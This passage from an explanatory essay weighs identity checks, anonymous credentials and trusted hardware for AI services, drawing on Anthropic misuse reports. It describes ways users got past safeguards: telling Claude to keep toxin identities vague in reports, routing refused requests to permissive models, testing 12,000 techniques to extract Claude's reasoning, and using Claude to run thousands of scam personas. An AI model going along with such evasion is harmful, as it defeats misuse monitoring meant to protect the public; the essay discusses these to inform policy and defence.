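In another case, a researcher redesigning toxins told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic concluded that a filter cannot reliably recognise intent in such work, and that the most advanced biological abilities are safe to offer only to trusted users. It wants to check users' accounts and institutions and keep enough data to notice misuse.

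The argument is similar for hacking, since security testers and criminal hackers both look for weak points in a network. Verified access would give the strongest tools to people who can show that they defend networks for a living. In February, Anthropic tightened checks on its programmes for security researchers, students and start-ups, because people often used these programmes to set up false accounts.

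Some proposals would also check the customers of cloud companies. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government require companies that rent out large amounts of computing power to verify their customers' identities, as banks do. The companies would keep records and report high-risk customers. The scheme would apply only to customers above a threshold of computing power, so it would not affect most developers. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule covering foreign customers of American cloud companies. The companies would have to report when such a customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

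Checking a few hundred companies that rent thousands of chips is much less intrusive than checking everyone who uses a chatbot. A company that trains a frontier model usually has lawyers, investors and a registered address, so it loses little privacy by giving its name. The scheme would still miss small-scale misuse, including most of the cases in Anthropic's reports, because those users didn't rent chips.

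Anthropic already asks some individuals for identification. It can require users to verify their identity when its systems detect signs of resale, or use from a country it does not serve, and it bans the accounts of those who fail. It accepts documents such as passports and driving licences, but not photocopies or student cards.

In the biology cases, though, Anthropic might have learned very little from a passport. The users were working scientists, some of them in countries that Anthropic does not serve. The first case was worrying because a military research institute was supposed to do the work. An overseer would want to know about the institution and the project, which a passport does not show.

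### What a register of users makes possible

A provider that knows its users' names and keeps their requests has a list of who asked what. People ask chatbots about illnesses, legal trouble, their employers and their doubts about the government. Searching such a list with a model could cost a few hundred dollars, based on the earlier example of reading a city's messages.

A provider can learn a lot by searching its users' activity. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. It argued that providers see threats that even governments miss, and that this could support policy and, in extreme cases, law enforcement. This helps when the project is a dangerous virus, but a government could ask for the same kind of search to find strike organisers or the sources of a newspaper story.

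Users may not know which company has their data. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude in ten days and passed off Claude's answers as its own model's. One customer, probably linked to the Chinese army, had uploaded footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. DeepSeek allegedly forwarded requests that contained working passwords for a Russian government database. If Anthropic's account is accurate, an American company saw all of this data without the customers' knowledge.

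Collecting identity documents creates another target for thieves. Anthropic uses an outside company, Persona, to check them. Persona holds the documents and selfies, but Anthropic can access them for purposes such as appeals, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks*. ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports that the US Government Accountability Office has warned about identity data being concentrated with such vendors, and that Wisconsin's governor vetoed an age-verification bill in April 2026 over similar concerns.

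A register can also identify the wrong person. In one of the hacking cases Anthropic described, criminals stole a company's access key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack others. Even a perfect register would have listed the company rather than the criminals. A register of customers would also not cover the provider's own leaders, who can use a model without opening an account.

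### One account per person, without a name

Anonymous credentials let a provider link a user's requests to one another without learning who the user is. Suppose Leila wants accounts with two AI services, Alpha and Beta.

1. Issue. Leila shows her passport to an issuer, such as a government office or a bank, which checks that she does not already have a credential. Her phone makes up a long random secret and sends it in a disguised form. The issuer signs it without seeing it, rather like signing a sealed envelope through carbon paper.
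2. Proof. When Leila opens an account with Alpha, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof that she holds a secret signed by the issuer. Alpha does not receive the secret, the signature or her name, and the issuer does not learn that she has opened an account.
3. Tag. Her phone also computes a tag for Alpha, and the proof shows that it used the signed secret to do so:

tag = hash(secret, service name)

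A hash is a function that turns any input into a short code. The same input always gives the same code, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code to the input. With invented and much shortened codes, Leila's accounts would look like this:

| | Alpha | Beta |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Leila's secret, "Alpha" | Leila's secret, "Beta" |
| Tag | 7C91 | E20F |
| Tag if she tries to open a second account | 7C91 again, so Alpha refuses | E20F again, so Beta refuses |

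If Alpha and Beta compare their user lists, Leila appears as 7C91 on one and E20F on the other, and nothing in the codes connects them. If Alpha bans Leila for misuse, it blocks 7C91, and she cannot come back under another name. Each service can still track what one user does over time, and that is the kind of evidence that built up in the espionage case.

The secret has to be random and long. If the phone used a nine-digit passport number instead, Alpha could compute the tags for all one billion possible numbers in a few seconds and look up Leila's. The issuer must not see the secret, or it could compute her tags and find all her accounts.

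Leila can still reveal her identity by paying with her own card, connecting from her home IP address or telling the chatbot her name. She would also need an anonymous way to pay and a tool such as Tor.

A ban at Alpha does not carry over to Beta, which protects Leila's privacy but also lets a serious offender start again at Beta. For the most dangerous abilities, both services could ask for a tag computed with a shared name, such as "advanced biology". They could then recognise a person who uses those abilities at both services, without linking her other accounts.

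In *Personhood Credentials*, Adler and colleagues (2024) proposed using credentials like these across the internet. People could show online services that they are human, not AI systems, without disclosing any other personal information. Governments or other trusted institutions could issue the credentials. They would not have to use biometrics, but one existing system, World ID, scans people's irises to check that nobody signs up twice. It gives each person a different code for each app.

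A dating scam that Anthropic found shows both why such credentials could be useful and how people might get round them. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas, which talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. If every profile had needed a credential, the studio would have had to recruit thousands of people. But a credential proves only that a person opened an account, not that the same person is writing the messages. The studio had already recruited some people to make the video calls that Claude could not, and another AI model suggested what they should write.

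### Borrowed, bought and state-issued credentials

People can lend or sell their credentials. At its peak, the copying that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba reached nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or roughly 860 per account. If each credential allowed 200 exchanges a day, the same traffic would need 15,000 credentials. Renting them at $50 each per month would cost $750,000 a month. That price would put off most small fraudsters but perhaps not a large technology company.

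The seller also risks her own access to the service, because if the provider bans her tag, she can't open another account. A ban would therefore be a much stronger penalty than it is now, but a mistaken ban would also be much worse, so users would need a way to appeal without giving their names.

Issuers would gain power over everyone who needs a credential. Narula warns that an authoritarian government can deny credentials to citizens it dislikes, which would matter more if people needed one to use AI at all. Competition would reduce each issuer's power, but someone who got a credential from each of five issuers could open five accounts.

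A government can also issue its agents credentials for 10,000 invented citizens, and Alpha could not tell these from the credentials of 10,000 real ones. Alpha could refuse all credentials from that government, but this would also shut out the country's dissidents. It might instead let an exile organisation or a university vouch for users, though either could make mistakes or come under pressure.

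Credentials can prove more than that the user is a person. A biosafety body could give researchers at laboratories it has inspected a credential that unlocks help with advanced biology, and the provider would learn only that the user works at one of them. This fits the biology cases better than a passport check. The anonymity would be weak if only 40 people qualified, just as a source with few colleagues is easy to identify.

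Some misuse is serious enough that someone will want to identify the user. A credential system could include an encrypted copy of the user's name that only an outside body could decrypt, and only with a court's approval. This resembles key escrow and shares some of its dangers, but it would disclose names in particular cases without opening anyone's private messages. Without something like it, a provider could ban a hacker but might be unable to help the police find him.

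### Private AI services on trusted hardware

A credential hides who is asking, but the provider can still read the question. Private AI services try to prevent this by running the model on trusted hardware:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, and outsiders get a matching public key that can check its signatures.
2. The chip creates a temporary encryption key and signs a statement about that key and the program it is running.
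3. The user's device checks the signature and the program, then encrypts the request so that only that chip should be able to read it.
4. The chip decrypts the request in its isolated area, runs the model, returns an encrypted answer and deletes the temporary key.

If everything works, the provider's staff cannot read the request, and there is no stored copy for a court to demand. The provider can still see which account connected and when, unless the service also uses anonymous credentials and relays.

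Meta uses this approach, under the name Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp. According to a critique on the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) blog, the system's guarantees depend on the company operating the machines and on the chips' makers, AMD and Nvidia. An attack called TPM-Fail extracted secret keys from hardware meant to protect them. Someone who obtained such a key from one of Meta's servers could use it on an ordinary computer to sign a false statement. WhatsApp would then encrypt messages for that computer, and whoever ran it could read them. Another attack, Battering RAM, used cheap equipment to read memory that the chip had supposedly encrypted.

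*AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, dkg's critique for the ACLU, considers Meta itself the most worrying attacker, because it has physical access to the machines and a government could order it to cheat. Outsiders can't fully check the software, because Meta had promised researchers compiled programs but the source code of only some components, and AI models are hard to audit in any case. The critique concludes that people who want AI in their chats should run it on their own devices.

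In *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024), Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues also preferred processing on the user's device. But they thought processing elsewhere might be compatible with end-to-end encryption if no third party could see or use the messages without breaking encryption, and if the system used a person's messages only to answer that person's requests.

Each view seems reasonable for a different kind of threat. Trusted hardware probably protects users well against a curious employee or a routine request for old records. It is less reliable against a determined company or government, since one extracted key might expose many users with little extra effort. A dissident whose life depends on secrecy should not rely on it, but it is still an improvement for someone who would otherwise send the same question to an ordinary chatbot.

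### Misuse checks inside the hardware

A provider could run its misuse filter in the same isolated area as the model. The filter would read each request and allow or refuse it without anyone at the company seeing the text. To catch an attack split into small tasks, the chip could keep a running score for each tag and block the tag if its score got too high.

Campaigns spread over thousands of accounts are harder to catch this way, because the system has to compare users with each other. The system could report, for example, that 400 accounts had sent almost identical requests in the same hour, without disclosing the requests. Anthropic identified the organisations behind the copying partly from metadata, which trusted hardware alone does not hide. Anthropic could probably still have blocked many of the accounts if relays and credentials had been used as well, but not identified who was behind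 them.

Human judgement is the hardest part to replace. In the first biology case, the filter had already blocked the requests, but investigators looked further because of the military institute. They found a platform that gave access to researchers in countries Anthropic does not serve and used zero data retention to hide their requests. Anthropic's account suggests that it learned much of this because the platform's developers also used Claude without zero data retention. It might have learned much less if the developers had been more careful.

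A compromise is to let staff read only the conversations that the filter flags. If a service handles 10 million conversations a day and the filter wrongly flags one in 10,000, staff would read about 1,000 innocent conversations daily. As with scanning on phones, users could not check what the filter was set to flag.

Publishing the filter would let users check it, but it would also help attackers. Anthropic says one developer tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to see which would make Claude disclose its reasoning. With a copy of the filter, an attacker could do this kind of testing on their own computer. Independent auditors could instead inspect the filter in secret and sign the approved version, and users' devices could be set to send data only to machines running that version. This would depend on the auditors and hardware being trustworthy, but the provider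 could no longer change the rules alone.

### Models without a provider

When people download a model and run it themselves, the provider has no account to ban or logs to search, and users can remove most safeguards. Anthropic warned that if developers openly release models copied from Claude, dangerous abilities could spread beyond any government's control. But many people use open models for ordinary work. China's Commerce Ministry cited nearly 200 American start-ups that had urged their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models.

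Open models therefore limit what identity checks on closed ones can achieve. When Claude would refuse a request, the biology platform that Anthropic investigated sent it to a more permissive model. Strict checks can still help if the alternatives are weaker. A researcher who wanted help adapting bird flu to mammals could get it only from Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic judged to have given limited assistance. The benefit lasts only as long as the strongest closed models stay well ahead of the ones anybody can download.

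Someone who runs a large open model for thousands of users still needs many chips, so customer checks at cloud companies could identify some of these operators. A small model can run on a laptop without a cloud company, so it is the most private option for a whistleblower, but no provider can see a hacker using one either.
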